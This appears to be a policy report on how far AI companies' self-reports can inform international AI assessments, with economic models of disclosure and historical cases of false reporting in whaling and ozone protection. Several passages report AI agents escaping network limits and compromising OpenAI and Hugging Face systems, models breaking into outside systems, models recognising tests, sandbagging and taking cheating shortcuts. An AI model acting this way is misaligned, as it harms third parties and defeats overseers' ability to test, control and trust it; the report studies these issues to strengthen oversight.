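# Company self-reports as a source for international monitoring of AI, and how far they can be relied on

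## How international assessments of AI work, and what they cannot see

Governments rely partly on international scientific assessments to learn what artificial intelligence (AI) can do and what harm it might cause. In these periodic reports, independent experts working under an international mandate summarise what researchers know about AI. The most important at present are the International AI Safety Report, which the British government started in 2023, and the reports of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations (UN) set up in 2025. The main report in each series appears about once a year.

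OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies hold the newest evidence about AI. They build the frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time (laws often define them by the computing power used in training). These companies run the first tests on a model, use it for their own staff's work and keep the logs when something goes wrong. They release some of this evidence in self-reports. A self-report is information about a company's own AI systems, practices or their effects that the company produces and gives to a government, an international body or the public. Examples include the safety document that accompanies a new model and a company's estimate of its electricity use. Governments and scientists could in principle use such reports to stay informed between assessments. How much they would gain depends on what the assessments already cover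 and where their evidence comes from.

### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It also commissioned a report on the state of the science, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union (EU). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has chaired the report from the start. An interim version came out in May 2024. The UK government dates the first full edition to January 2025, shortly before a summit in France. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition and came out on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India.

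PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) says that more than 100 experts contributed to the report's second edition. A panel of nominees from more than 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) advised them. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank briefing, counts 220 pages and 1,451 references. The reference list is long because the writers synthesise evidence that others have produced. They make no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) explains.

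The drafting rules favour speed. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School, noted that the British government had given the chair, Bengio, full editorial control. Government representatives could comment and put a dissent on record, as Ireland's did over a tone it found excessively negative. In the later *Second Key Update* by Bengio (2025), the advisory panel again gives only technical feedback. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and a full cycle usually takes five to seven years.

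The team issued two "key updates" in 2025, between editions of its annual report. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article accompanying the first update, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote that no single annual report could capture the pace of change. At the time, the best models solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days. When the UN's experts reported in July 2026, the top score was 88%. The updates give readers newer information between editions, but they are shorter than the full report and cover only selected developments.

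### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to the panel's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, the Secretary-General recommended 40, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No more than two members may share a nationality. Members come from universities, companies, civil society and the technical community, and serve in a personal capacity. They elected Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa as their first co-chairs. A secretariat in the UN's digital technology office supports the panel, but the UN does not review or approve its findings.

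The Panel's mandate is to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain. It must give the UN an annual report and may add thematic briefs (shorter papers on single issues) when it sees a need. It may also form working groups and consult outside experts informally. Nothing in its own account of the mandate gives it power to demand documents from a company or to examine an unreleased model.

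The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI produced its first report in under four months. Its members first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day plenary and more than 60 online meetings. Governments received it days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The next annual report will inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the UN's page for the *Preliminary Report*.

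The two assessments are less separate than one would expect from their mandates. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other. Bernhard Schölkopf, Teresa Ludermir and Balaraman Ravindran sit on the Panel and also appear in the author list of the 2026 safety report. The Panel cites that report, including for its central claim about what companies do not disclose. A government should therefore be slow to count agreement between the two as two independent findings.

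### The evidence dilemma and the information gap

The central problem in both the Panel's report and its public summary is what its members call the evidence dilemma. Good AI policy depends on scientific evidence, but the technology changes so fast that the chance to act may pass before the evidence is firm. A government that acts early may regulate a danger that never arrives, or miss the one that does, while waiting may mean the technology is already in use everywhere. Faster information from companies would ease the dilemma but not remove it, because some effects, such as those on employment, take years to show up in anyone's data.

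Part of the delay comes from what the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) calls an "information asymmetry" between companies and society. Developers can observe their own systems in ways that nobody else can, and they largely design the methods for evaluating those systems' safety. Apart from some disclosures required by law, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent third parties rigorously assess to a common standard, and concludes that assurance about AI depends largely on "developer goodwill".

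Suppose a company wants to test whether its new model could help an amateur produce a dangerous pathogen. The company picks the questions, or hires someone to pick them. It chooses which version of the model to test and how hard to push for a dangerous answer. It also sets the score above which it will hold the model back or add safeguards. The Panel points out that developers define these thresholds themselves, with no standard evaluation and no outside check. The company then decides how much of all this to publish. A ministry that reads the published summary learns the outcome of choices it did not witness.

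The ministry lacks verification, which means checking a reported claim against evidence that the reporter does not control. An outside evaluator, which is independent of the company and tests its models or examines its records, can provide some verification, but how much depends on its access. One method the Panel discusses is to train a small program on a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest. For a closed model, whose inner workings the company keeps private, outsiders can assess such a program only if the company lets a trusted evaluator examine those workings.

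A company can publish every result in good faith and still give readers a wrong idea of its model, because the company may have the wrong idea too. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests during training, in which case a high score reflects recall. Many older tests are now so easy that they no longer separate a very capable model from a better one. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, and researchers have shown that a model can deliberately underperform. These problems are a reason to ask for the test conditions and raw records along with the scores.

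Governments would struggle to produce the missing evidence on their own. According to the Panel, private firms made 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, and most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to keep up with the technology. Companies therefore make the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and hold the records that explain them.

### Gaps about development and gaps about effects

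The Panel ends its report with areas in which it could not yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains on single tasks add up to gains for a whole economy;
- what AI will do to jobs, especially for people early in their careers;
- how far AI helps non-state groups misuse chemistry and biology;
- AI's use of energy, water and minerals, for which no standard measurement and reporting exists across a system's life;
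- the full impact of the global supply chain, from mines to discarded hardware;
- whether the existing instruments of AI governance work;
- how individual use of AI adds up to effects on culture, autonomy and social cohesion.

A company's report on the effects of its AI would cover matters such as jobs, productivity or energy. A report on development covers how the company makes and runs its AI, including what the models can do, how much computing power went into them, what incidents occurred, and how far the company uses AI to do AI research. Outsiders can often measure effects without the company's help. The Panel cites one study in which employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% in relative terms, and another in which Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The two results are hard to reconcile, and the Panel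 attributes the difference to different institutions. But both studies use employment data from outside the AI companies, so other researchers can return to the data and debate the results.

Development leaves fewer traces, and the hardest part to observe is internal use, meaning a company's own use of a model, often before or without public release. Outsiders cannot test a model that only employees can access. Internal use might also speed up the development of better AI, so a government that sees only released models could have an outdated view of the frontier. The Panel's list of seven gaps has no entry for internal use. Its members call the list a set of examples, so the omission does not necessarily mean that they consider the subject unimportant. Still, a company that reported only on those seven gaps would leave out internal use almost entirely.

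### The objection that the Panel relies on what it criticises

A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a critique, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They agreed with the report's warning about developers who assess their own systems, but pointed out that the Panel's claims about AI capabilities rest heavily on evidence from developers or organisations close to them, such as benchmark scores and the estimate of how quickly the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling. They argued that the Panel cannot call self-assessment a structural weakness and then use its results without stating how it corrects for that weakness.

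The charge is partly right. The Panel took its benchmark chart from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects such scores, and the best-known estimates of doubling times come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Neither is a developer, and "developer-adjacent" covers a wide range of groups, from those that repeat a company's figures to those that run their own experiments on models they can access. But the Panel clearly depends on developers elsewhere. It supports a statement about malicious uses of AI with a report by Anthropic on an espionage campaign that the company had detected and disrupted. The Panel probably had no other source, since Anthropic held the logs.

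A small discrepancy shows why the origin of a figure matters. Bengio and colleagues give the best FrontierMath score at the start of 2025 as about 10%, while the Panel that Bengio co-chairs gives it as 19%. The difference may come from which models each counted, who ran the test or what settings they used, but a reader cannot tell from the percentages. The Panel could meet much of the objection, with little extra work, by labelling each capability figure with who ran the test and what access they had.

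Tucker and colleagues ask for more than labels. They want the Panel to publish how it weighs evidence and settles disagreements, to keep a public record of its deliberations and the evidence it receives, and to present competing views where no consensus exists. They also want itemised declarations of members' interests and a standing committee on conflicts, together with pooled funding and a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat. The donors to the first report were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but the report gave no amounts or conditions. The critics say explicitly that this is not evidence of capture. (Dignum has a history here, which the article discloses: she sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel.)

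The Panel's *FAQ* predates the critique but addresses one part of it by stating that members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. That rule concerns who sits on the Panel and does not cover how the Panel should treat a figure whose only source is the company it describes.

Another critic, Salvaggio (2026), objected in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the Panel defines AI without referring to the people who develop and train it. This affects company reports because someone who starts from that definition will ask a company about the properties of a system, and may never ask who approved its release.

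### The thematic briefs since July

The Panel has issued two briefs since its preliminary report, neither on a topic it had given as an example in July. The first, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, came out on 21 September 2026 as an unedited advance version. It concerns events between May and July, when AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

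The Panel drew on disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research, which goes some way towards the correction that the July critics had asked for. Hugging Face, as the victim, had its own account of the incident, and METR was neither attacker nor victim. An incident that extends beyond one company leaves a second set of records, so it is easier to verify than one that stays inside. The Panel also noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. That is the main argument for collecting incident reports internationally. These reports give notice that an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm, or has escaped its limits. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel reminded governments that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity have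 long had incident reporting systems.

The brief drew a second critique from the Umeå group. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued that the Panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a puzzle about the model. In their view, the agents took harmful shortcuts because their builders had set them up with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules. They would rather ask who built and deployed the system, and what incentives those people had to skip careful security work. They also warned against reading the agents' written reasoning as if a person had written it.

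The Panel also addressed the company's part. In its press release, it gave the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, before turning to the "more insidious" concern that training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. The Panel and its critics disagree about emphasis, which matters in deciding what incident reports should cover. A report that describes only what the model did will help the Panel's line of inquiry but give its critics little to work with. A form that also covered who had configured the test environment, what warnings staff had seen and when they acted would be useful to both.

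The second brief dealt with how countries can build up their own AI capacity. Its entry in the UN Innovation Network's library, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, is dated 20 November 2026. Two days later, on the eve of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) quoted the brief's main message, that countries can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build their own. The Panel still described the economy-wide productivity gains from frontier models as uncertain, which was one of the July gaps.

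### Peer review against current data

In 2024, before the first full safety report was published and before the UN had agreed on a panel, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues wrote that scientific rigour calls for an emphasis on peer-reviewed research, which rules out the most current information because industry leaders keep it proprietary. The interim report of May 2024 relied solely on published sources of "high quality" and had no mechanism for including proprietary or classified data.

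In practice the assessors had already loosened the rule. Much important AI research never goes through peer review, because researchers want to release it quickly, and the interim report acknowledged that some of its sources had not been peer reviewed. The barrier that matters is therefore publication. Once a company posts a figure, assessors can cite it with whatever caution seems right, but they cannot use an unpublished figure, however sound it may be. Regular self-reports would make some unpublished figures citable, which is roughly the aim of the OECD's voluntary reporting framework.

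Pouget and colleagues proposed two institutions because they did not think one could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government at once. The UN would run a slow process modeled on the IPCC, with member states closely involved, while independent scientists outside the UN would write a narrower annual report on advanced AI and draw on a wider range of sources. The General Assembly instead gave the UN an annual report that scientists write without needing government approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* calls the balance between scientific freedom and political legitimacy fragile. The choice of design may matter little for access to company data, since neither design includes a right to see it.

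If assessors take in more company data, they lose the filter of peer review, and Pouget and colleagues warned that conflicts of interest, legal worries and competition could bias what companies share. They called for rigorous vetting of sources instead. Peer review would be a weak safeguard here anyway, because a referee judges whether a manuscript's method supports its conclusion, usually without access to the underlying logs. When a company reports how much computing power it used, or how often its agents broke their limits, the main doubt is whether the number is true and complete, and someone has to see records that the company cannot edit to settle that.

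## What companies would report, and when they have reason to tell the truth

In April 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies regularly share safety information with governments, one another and independent experts. A public collection called the AI Incident Database already held over 2,000 reports, but they covered only tangible harm from systems in use. The proposal added near misses, test results and models still in training. Three of the ten researchers behind it did the work at Google DeepMind, so the idea came partly from the industry that would have to do the reporting.

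### Who would see what

The proposal sorts information into three categories, and the category decides who receives it.

| Category | Examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Architecture, data, computing power and training goals of current and upcoming models; usage statistics | Governments only |
| Risks and harms | Safety tests before and after release; incidents and near misses; evidence of dangerous capabilities | Governments, other developers, independent experts |
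| Mitigations | Safeguards, monitoring, security standards and staff screening, including cases where procedures failed | Governments, other developers, independent experts |

Most trade secrets fall under development and deployment, so only governments would see that information. After an accident, a competitor would learn what hazardous use had occurred, but nothing about the model's architecture, data or computing power. Some information fits two categories. For example, a new way of making a model behave safely is a safeguard other companies should know about, but it may also be a commercial advantage. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and do not draw a precise line between the categories.

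Only companies that contributed information would receive it from others. Reports to competitors and experts could leave out the reporting company's name, although a reader might guess it from the tests. Governments would see the name, and they would need secure systems, staff who understand the material, legal power to act on it, and independence.

The scheme protects commercial secrets more carefully than dangerous knowledge. Under its biosecurity appendix, only governments would receive the list of biological data used in training, but governments, rival companies and outside experts would all receive results on whether the model can explain how to obtain a pandemic pathogen. Sharing these results can be defended because a rival's next model may be able to do the same, but it puts a lot of trust in the recipients' security.

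The proposal has some large gaps for international monitoring. It names American and British bodies as recipients, so the UN's scientific panel would depend on governments or individual experts to pass information on, and confidentiality might stop them. It has no separate entry for internal use and hardly mentions effects on jobs and energy. Kolt and colleagues also leave open whether a company should report a fixed number of days before release or when a model crosses a capability threshold. They say little about how anyone would check the reports, beyond suggesting legal penalties for misreporting and auditors approved by regulators.

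### Four ways a report can fail

Kolt and colleagues use "misreporting" for anything inaccurate or incomplete, deliberate or not. It helps to distinguish between kinds of misreporting, because they need different remedies. Suppose a company runs ten tests for dangerous biological knowledge and its model gives worrying answers in two.

- The report omits something if it describes only the eight reassuring tests. Every sentence in it may be true.
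- The report is false if it says that the model passed all ten.
- The report contains an honest mistake if the company believes its results but the tests were too easy to reveal what the model knows.
- The report is out of date if the company has retrained the model since the tests.

An inspector can catch a false claim by comparing the report with the company's records. To catch an omission, the inspector needs a complete list of the tests, including those the company never mentioned. Neither check reveals an honest mistake, because the records contain the same error as the report. Penalties help little with honest mistakes, except by making companies more careful. The remedy for out-of-date reports is to shorten the reporting delay, which is the time between an event or measurement and when its intended reader can see it.

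Companies can also omit incidents unintentionally. When Anthropic first searched its records for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems, it missed one of the four it later disclosed, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026).

### Models that recognise tests

Honest mistakes are a growing problem because newer models often recognise tests. A safety test puts a model in an artificial situation, such as one with an easy way to cheat, and the tester assumes the model would act the same way in real work. That assumption may be wrong if the model changes its behaviour when a situation looks like a test.

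The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published findings on this in December 2026. It had tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, before release. In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI warned more generally that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

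The 96% figure does not show that the model behaved differently in 96% of runs, because a model can consider that it may be in a test and then act exactly as it would have anyway. Anthropic uses a stricter measure, which counts the audit transcripts in which the model's internal activity links awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a result of 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the post, cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

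Experiments on other models suggest that tests can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is in real use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs in an environment that tempted it to cheat. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. peralice describes this work, which took a few days and used one environment, as very tentative. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, found that all six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, so the tests made them look less safe than they were.

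Hsu and Arnesen's explanation might account for both results. In their experiment, telling a model that it was being tested did not significantly change its score, but telling it what the test measured did. A correct description moved the score in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. In the added line, peralice also told the model what the benchmark measured.

A reader therefore cannot correct a company's safety scores by adding or subtracting a standard amount. Using an outside evaluator does not solve the problem either, since AISI is one and its test raised the model's suspicion almost every time. Comparing tests with real use would help more, but this requires usage records that the companies hold. OpenAI has started to track the difference, which would be useful to include on any reporting form. Until companies report it, they can at least acknowledge the uncertainty. Anthropic's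 *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

### Why silence can count against a company

Omissions and falsehoods depend much more on incentives. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that firms will often disclose what they know even when no law requires it. Buyers take silence as a sign of bad news, so a firm with anything better than the worst news gains by disclosing it.

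Suppose three AI companies have safety scores of 90, 60 and 30. Customers know the three scores but not which company has which, and they value each company at the score they expect it to have. A company can prove its score or stay silent, but cannot lie.

1. If all three stay silent, customers value each at the average, which is 60. The company with 90 does better by publishing its score.
2. Customers now know that the two silent companies have 60 and 30, and value each at 45. The company with 60 does better by publishing.
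3. Only the company with 30 is still silent, and customers can work out its score. It has nothing left to hide.

This argument relies on several conditions that often fail for AI, so governments cannot simply wait for companies to report.

The most important condition is that customers can check the claims. If they cannot, the company with 30 can announce a score of 90 as easily as the company that earned it. Customers then have no reason to believe any of the companies, so they go back to valuing all three at 60. Verification therefore helps honest companies as well as readers, because a good company cannot otherwise show that it is better than the others.

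Companies must also have little to lose by disclosing. Suppose that publishing a score gives away secrets worth 20. The best company still publishes, because 90 minus 20 is 70, which is more than the 60 it would get if everyone were silent. The middle company would get 40 by publishing and 45 by staying silent alongside the worst. Disclosure can therefore stop after one company, and the worst company benefits from the middle one's silence. If customers already took silence to mean 30, the middle company would publish after all, so the outcome also depends on what customers expect. AI companies would probably lose the most by disclosing details of training, which is why Kolt and colleagues would reserve those details for governments.

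Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, identified another problem in 1985: readers may not know whether a firm has any evidence to disclose. Suppose each of the three companies has a 50% chance of never having run the safety test, and those that ran it and scored 90 or 60 publish their results. A silent company may then be untested, with a true score of 90, 60 or 30, or it may have run the test and scored 30. These four cases are equally likely, so customers value a silent company at their average, 52.5. A company that knows it scored 30 therefore gains 22.5 by staying silent, because customers can't tell it from an untested one.

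If a law requires companies to report test results but not to run the tests, a company that fears a bad result can skip the tests. Kolt and colleagues warned that a duty to disclose might deter some developers from testing rigorously. A form could reduce this problem by requiring certain tests and a list of all the tests the company ran.

Readers must also be willing and able to act on what they conclude from a company's silence. Customers can buy from another company, but a scientific panel has nothing to withhold from a company that doesn't answer. Kolt and colleagues' rule that only contributors receive information would penalize silence, although a company well ahead of its rivals may not want their information very much.

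### Owning up to a violation

A company that reports a serious incident or a broken rule is giving bad news about itself. Whether it reports depends on the penalty for coming forward and on how likely the authorities are to find out anyway. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, analysed this choice by adding self-reporting to the standard economic model of law enforcement, in which the authorities catch only some violators.

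If a company faces a 15 million dollar fine and a 20% chance of detection, staying silent costs it 3 million on average. A company that cares only about the average cost will come forward only if the penalty for doing so is below 3 million. A government that sets the penalty just under that level gets the report and gives up almost no deterrence, since breaking the rule still costs nearly 3 million. Kaplow and Shavell identified two gains from such a scheme. The authorities save the effort of detecting the companies that report, and those companies face a certain penalty instead of the risk of a larger one.

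Full amnesty would bring in more reports, but it would also weaken deterrence, because a company could break the rule, report it and face no penalty. Kolt and colleagues suggested legal protection for companies that take part in reporting, but the model gives a reason to limit that protection when the report concerns a violation. The argument for amnesty is stronger for near misses and for incidents in which the company broke no rule, because there is less to deter and the reports are more useful for learning.

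Bad publicity can keep a company silent even if the government promises not to fine it. Suppose the news would cost the company 5 million in lost business, however it came out. Staying silent would then cost 4 million on average (20% of 20 million), while coming forward would cost 5 million even without a fine. A confidential report to a government could avoid much of that loss, but the public and other scientists would learn less.

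Companies also know more than the authorities about their chances of getting caught. *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*, a later economic paper, models violators who learn their own chance of detection before deciding whether to report. If the penalty for a self-reported violation is 3 million, a company that puts its chance of detection at 50% will report, because silence would cost it 7.5 million on average. A company that puts its chance at 5% will not, because silence would cost it only 750,000 on average. The victim may notice if an AI agent breaks into another firm's computers, but perhaps only employees will ever know if it breaks a limit inside its developer's own network. Self-reports would therefore overrepresent incidents that outsiders could see, and few reports of internal incidents would be weak evidence that few had happened.

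### What the theory predicts

Under voluntary reporting, the companies with the best results are likely to publish the most and to be most specific about claims that readers can check. Companies are likely to give vague answers, or none, where disclosure would help competitors or where outsiders don't know the evidence exists, as with internal use of AI. They will probably omit information more often than they lie about it, because an omission is harder to prove and easier to excuse.

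Compulsory reporting should produce more reports and leave fewer companies reporting nothing. Without inspection, though, a law may barely change a company's chance of being caught, and compliance would then depend heavily on the size of the fine. Companies will probably comply most fully on matters that others can observe. On other matters, they will be tempted to read the questions narrowly or avoid collecting evidence they would have to report.

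Inspection raises the chance of detection. If access to company records raised it from 20% to 60%, the company in the example would come forward at any penalty below 9 million, rather than only below 3 million. False statements and omissions should become rarer in the areas that inspectors can reach, and companies that still hide things should do so outside those areas. Inspection should reduce honest mistakes and out-of-date figures much less, because they aren't attempts to hide anything.

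These predictions assume that companies weigh only gains and losses of this kind. A company might also report because its staff would otherwise leak the news, because it wants a reputation for candour, or because its managers think it is right. The clearest evidence of such motives would be a company promptly disclosing a damaging incident that it had no legal duty to report and that outsiders were unlikely to discover.

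## Three older international systems in which self-reports proved false

Governments agreed to send regular declarations to international bodies to help manage whaling, protect the ozone layer and limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The bodies used these declarations to set limits or to check that members were keeping their promises. In all three systems, some declarations turned out to be badly wrong. The reporters were states, which had different reasons for hiding things than companies do, but the international bodies, like today's AI assessors, depended on information from the parties they were watching.

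### Soviet whaling

Fifteen nations signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1946. Its governing body, the International Whaling Commission (IWC), set limits on how many whales its members could kill. Members had to report the number, species, sex, length and location of their catches to the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics. The IWC's scientists used these figures to assess whale populations and recommend catch limits.

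The Soviet Union began to falsify its whaling figures in 1948. In *Too Much Is Never Enough*, Ivashchenko and Clapham reconstructed the true catches from formerly secret industry reports and other sources, and interviewed former whalers and scientists. They estimate that Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales and failed to report almost 180,000 of them.

| Whales | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
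| Humpback, Antarctic | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Sperm, Antarctic | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Southern right, Antarctic | 4 | 3,368 |
| Fin, Antarctic | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| Sperm, North Pacific | 132,505 | 157,680 |
| All species, Antarctic | 185,768 | 338,336 |
| All species, North Pacific | 169,615 | 194,177 |

For reasons that remain unclear, the fleets reported more fin whales than they killed. This offsets some of the under-reporting of other species, so the totals understate the falsification. About 190,000 whales are missing from the reports for the under-reported species alone. The pressure came from the state plan. Whalers who met their production targets earned bonuses of 25% to 60% of their salary, and planners often raised the next year's target to whatever the fleet had just achieved.

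False details also led the IWC to make a bad decision. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific killed many undersized female sperm whales and recorded most of them as males. Other members concluded that whalers were taking too many males, so the IWC lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift the hunt towards females, which are smaller. But the Soviet fleets had already severely depleted the females.

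Other countries had plenty of clues that the Soviet reports were false. Humpback populations off eastern Australia and in Oceania collapsed in the early 1960s, and shore whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand had to close. Soviet fleets returned two metal tags that researchers had fired into humpbacks, but said they came from a sperm whale and a fin whale. The Soviet Union also ran four fleets in the Antarctic to fill a quota that two could easily have filled. Sidney Holt, one of three scientists the IWC had asked to assess the whale stocks, found the Soviet data "all over the place", and his group ignored most of it.

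Nobody made a formal accusation. Norway feared that the Soviet Union would walk out, and the IWC's procedures allowed members to report only their own violations.

Norway proposed international observers in 1954, but they did not board the factory ships until 1972. The Soviet Union, often with help from Japan, kept attaching conditions. According to a secret Soviet report from the 1961–62 season, 60% of Soviet Antarctic catches broke the rules, which explains the reluctance. The fleets did carry Soviet state inspectors, who sometimes fined captains for killing undersized whales. In 1968, after one fleet fell far behind its monthly target, the ministry told the inspectors to help the captains meet the plan.

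The international observers ended the largest illegal catches but not all cheating. The Soviet Union and Japan carried observers from each other's country on their fleets. According to Ivashchenko and Clapham, some Japanese observers knew about illegal catches and went along with them while Japan was buying Soviet whale meat.

The true numbers eventually came from insiders. According to NOAA Fisheries, the US government's fisheries agency, Alexei Yablokov, a science adviser to Boris Yeltsin, told an American biologist in 1993 that the Soviet Union had under-reported its whale catches. Yablokov published the facts in 1994, 46 years after the falsification began. The industry had kept accurate records for its own research and administration, and *Illegal Soviet Whaling* (2016) credits Soviet biologists with preserving many of these secret records.

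Even these records have gaps, and *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific*, an earlier reconstruction, had to estimate sperm whale catches for years in which no true data survive. The Soviet Union reported killing 11 North Pacific right whales. Ivashchenko and Clapham put the true figure at 681, and ODU Magazine reports that a later count raised it to 762. Only about 30 of these whales remained in the eastern North Pacific in 2012.

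Soviet whaling had ended seven years before the disclosure, so the true figures could correct the scientific record but not the quotas. Clapham describes how he and Ivashchenko compared the lengths of sperm whales in the secret Soviet records with those that Japanese fleets had reported from the same ocean in the 1960s, and found that Japan had falsified its data too. But in 2014 the two researchers judged that oversight of whaling was essentially where it had been 40 years earlier.

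The whaling case shows how valuable insiders' records can be and how late they can arrive. Revealing these records was illegal in the Soviet Union, and they came out only after the state collapsed.

### CFC-11 and the ozone layer

CFC-11 is an industrial gas, used mostly in insulating foam, that destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase out CFC production worldwide by 2010. They report each year on the controlled substances to the Ozone Secretariat, a UN office that compiles the data for their annual meeting. From 2006 onwards, countries reported close to zero CFC-11 production.

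Measurements of CFC-11 in the air provided a check on these reports. Old foam and refrigeration equipment still leak the gas, but the leaks should shrink as the stock runs down, so its concentration should fall faster and faster. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline instead slowed by about half after 2012 at measuring stations far from any factory.

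They then worked out where the extra gas came from. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by 50%, which pointed to a source in the north. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels had also begun to rise and fall each autumn with those of other industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia. Using a simple model of the atmosphere, they estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 25%, or 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000.

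Two other explanations were possible. Changes in air circulation could have slowed the decline, but more detailed simulations suggested that these might account for only up to half of the apparent increase. Old foam might also have started leaking faster, for example as builders demolished old buildings, but the leak rate would have had to double in 15 years to fit the data, which Montzka and colleagues thought improbable. They concluded that someone was probably making new CFC-11 and not reporting it.

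*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Nobody has identified the source of the rest. By then there was also evidence that 18 Chinese companies were using CFC-11 in foam, according to the trade press article *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* (HVAC&R News). China's environment ministry disputed the scientists' findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties.

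It is unclear whether Chinese officials knew that their reports were wrong. The producers were breaking Chinese law and had good reason to hide from their own government. When the authorities inspected factories, they found only a very small fraction of what the air measurements implied, though they reported arrests, seizures and demolished plants, according to idw, a German science news service. A national report can therefore be false because the government lies or because companies deceive the government. A government that passed on AI companies' reports to an international body could likewise pass on false ones without knowing it.

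The system took roughly five years to detect the increase, which began after 2012 and was made public in May 2018, but the response was much faster. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, found that global emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes in a single year and returned to about their level before 2013. Emissions from eastern China also returned to their earlier level. Park, Prinn and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, suggest that timely reporting and action by Chinese industry and government may have prevented a substantial delay in the recovery of the ozone layer.

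The atmospheric measurements exposed the false reports, but they were much less precise about production, so they could not replace accurate reports. Most of the new CFC-11 probably went into foam, which holds it for decades, so only a fraction of what the factories made had escaped. In their later paper, Montzka and colleagues could estimate only that unreported production averaged between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018.

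The case also led to some changes in the Protocol. Countries now report cases of illegal production and consumption to the Ozone Secretariat, which had received 31 by 2026. They also agreed to expand atmospheric monitoring, but the expansion has been slow. In November 2025 the Meeting of the Parties asked the Secretariat, in *Decision XXXVII/1*, to keep evaluating possible sites for new stations, and countries were still discussing pilot sites the following July, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute. NRDC, an American environmental group, points out that several regions have no stations.

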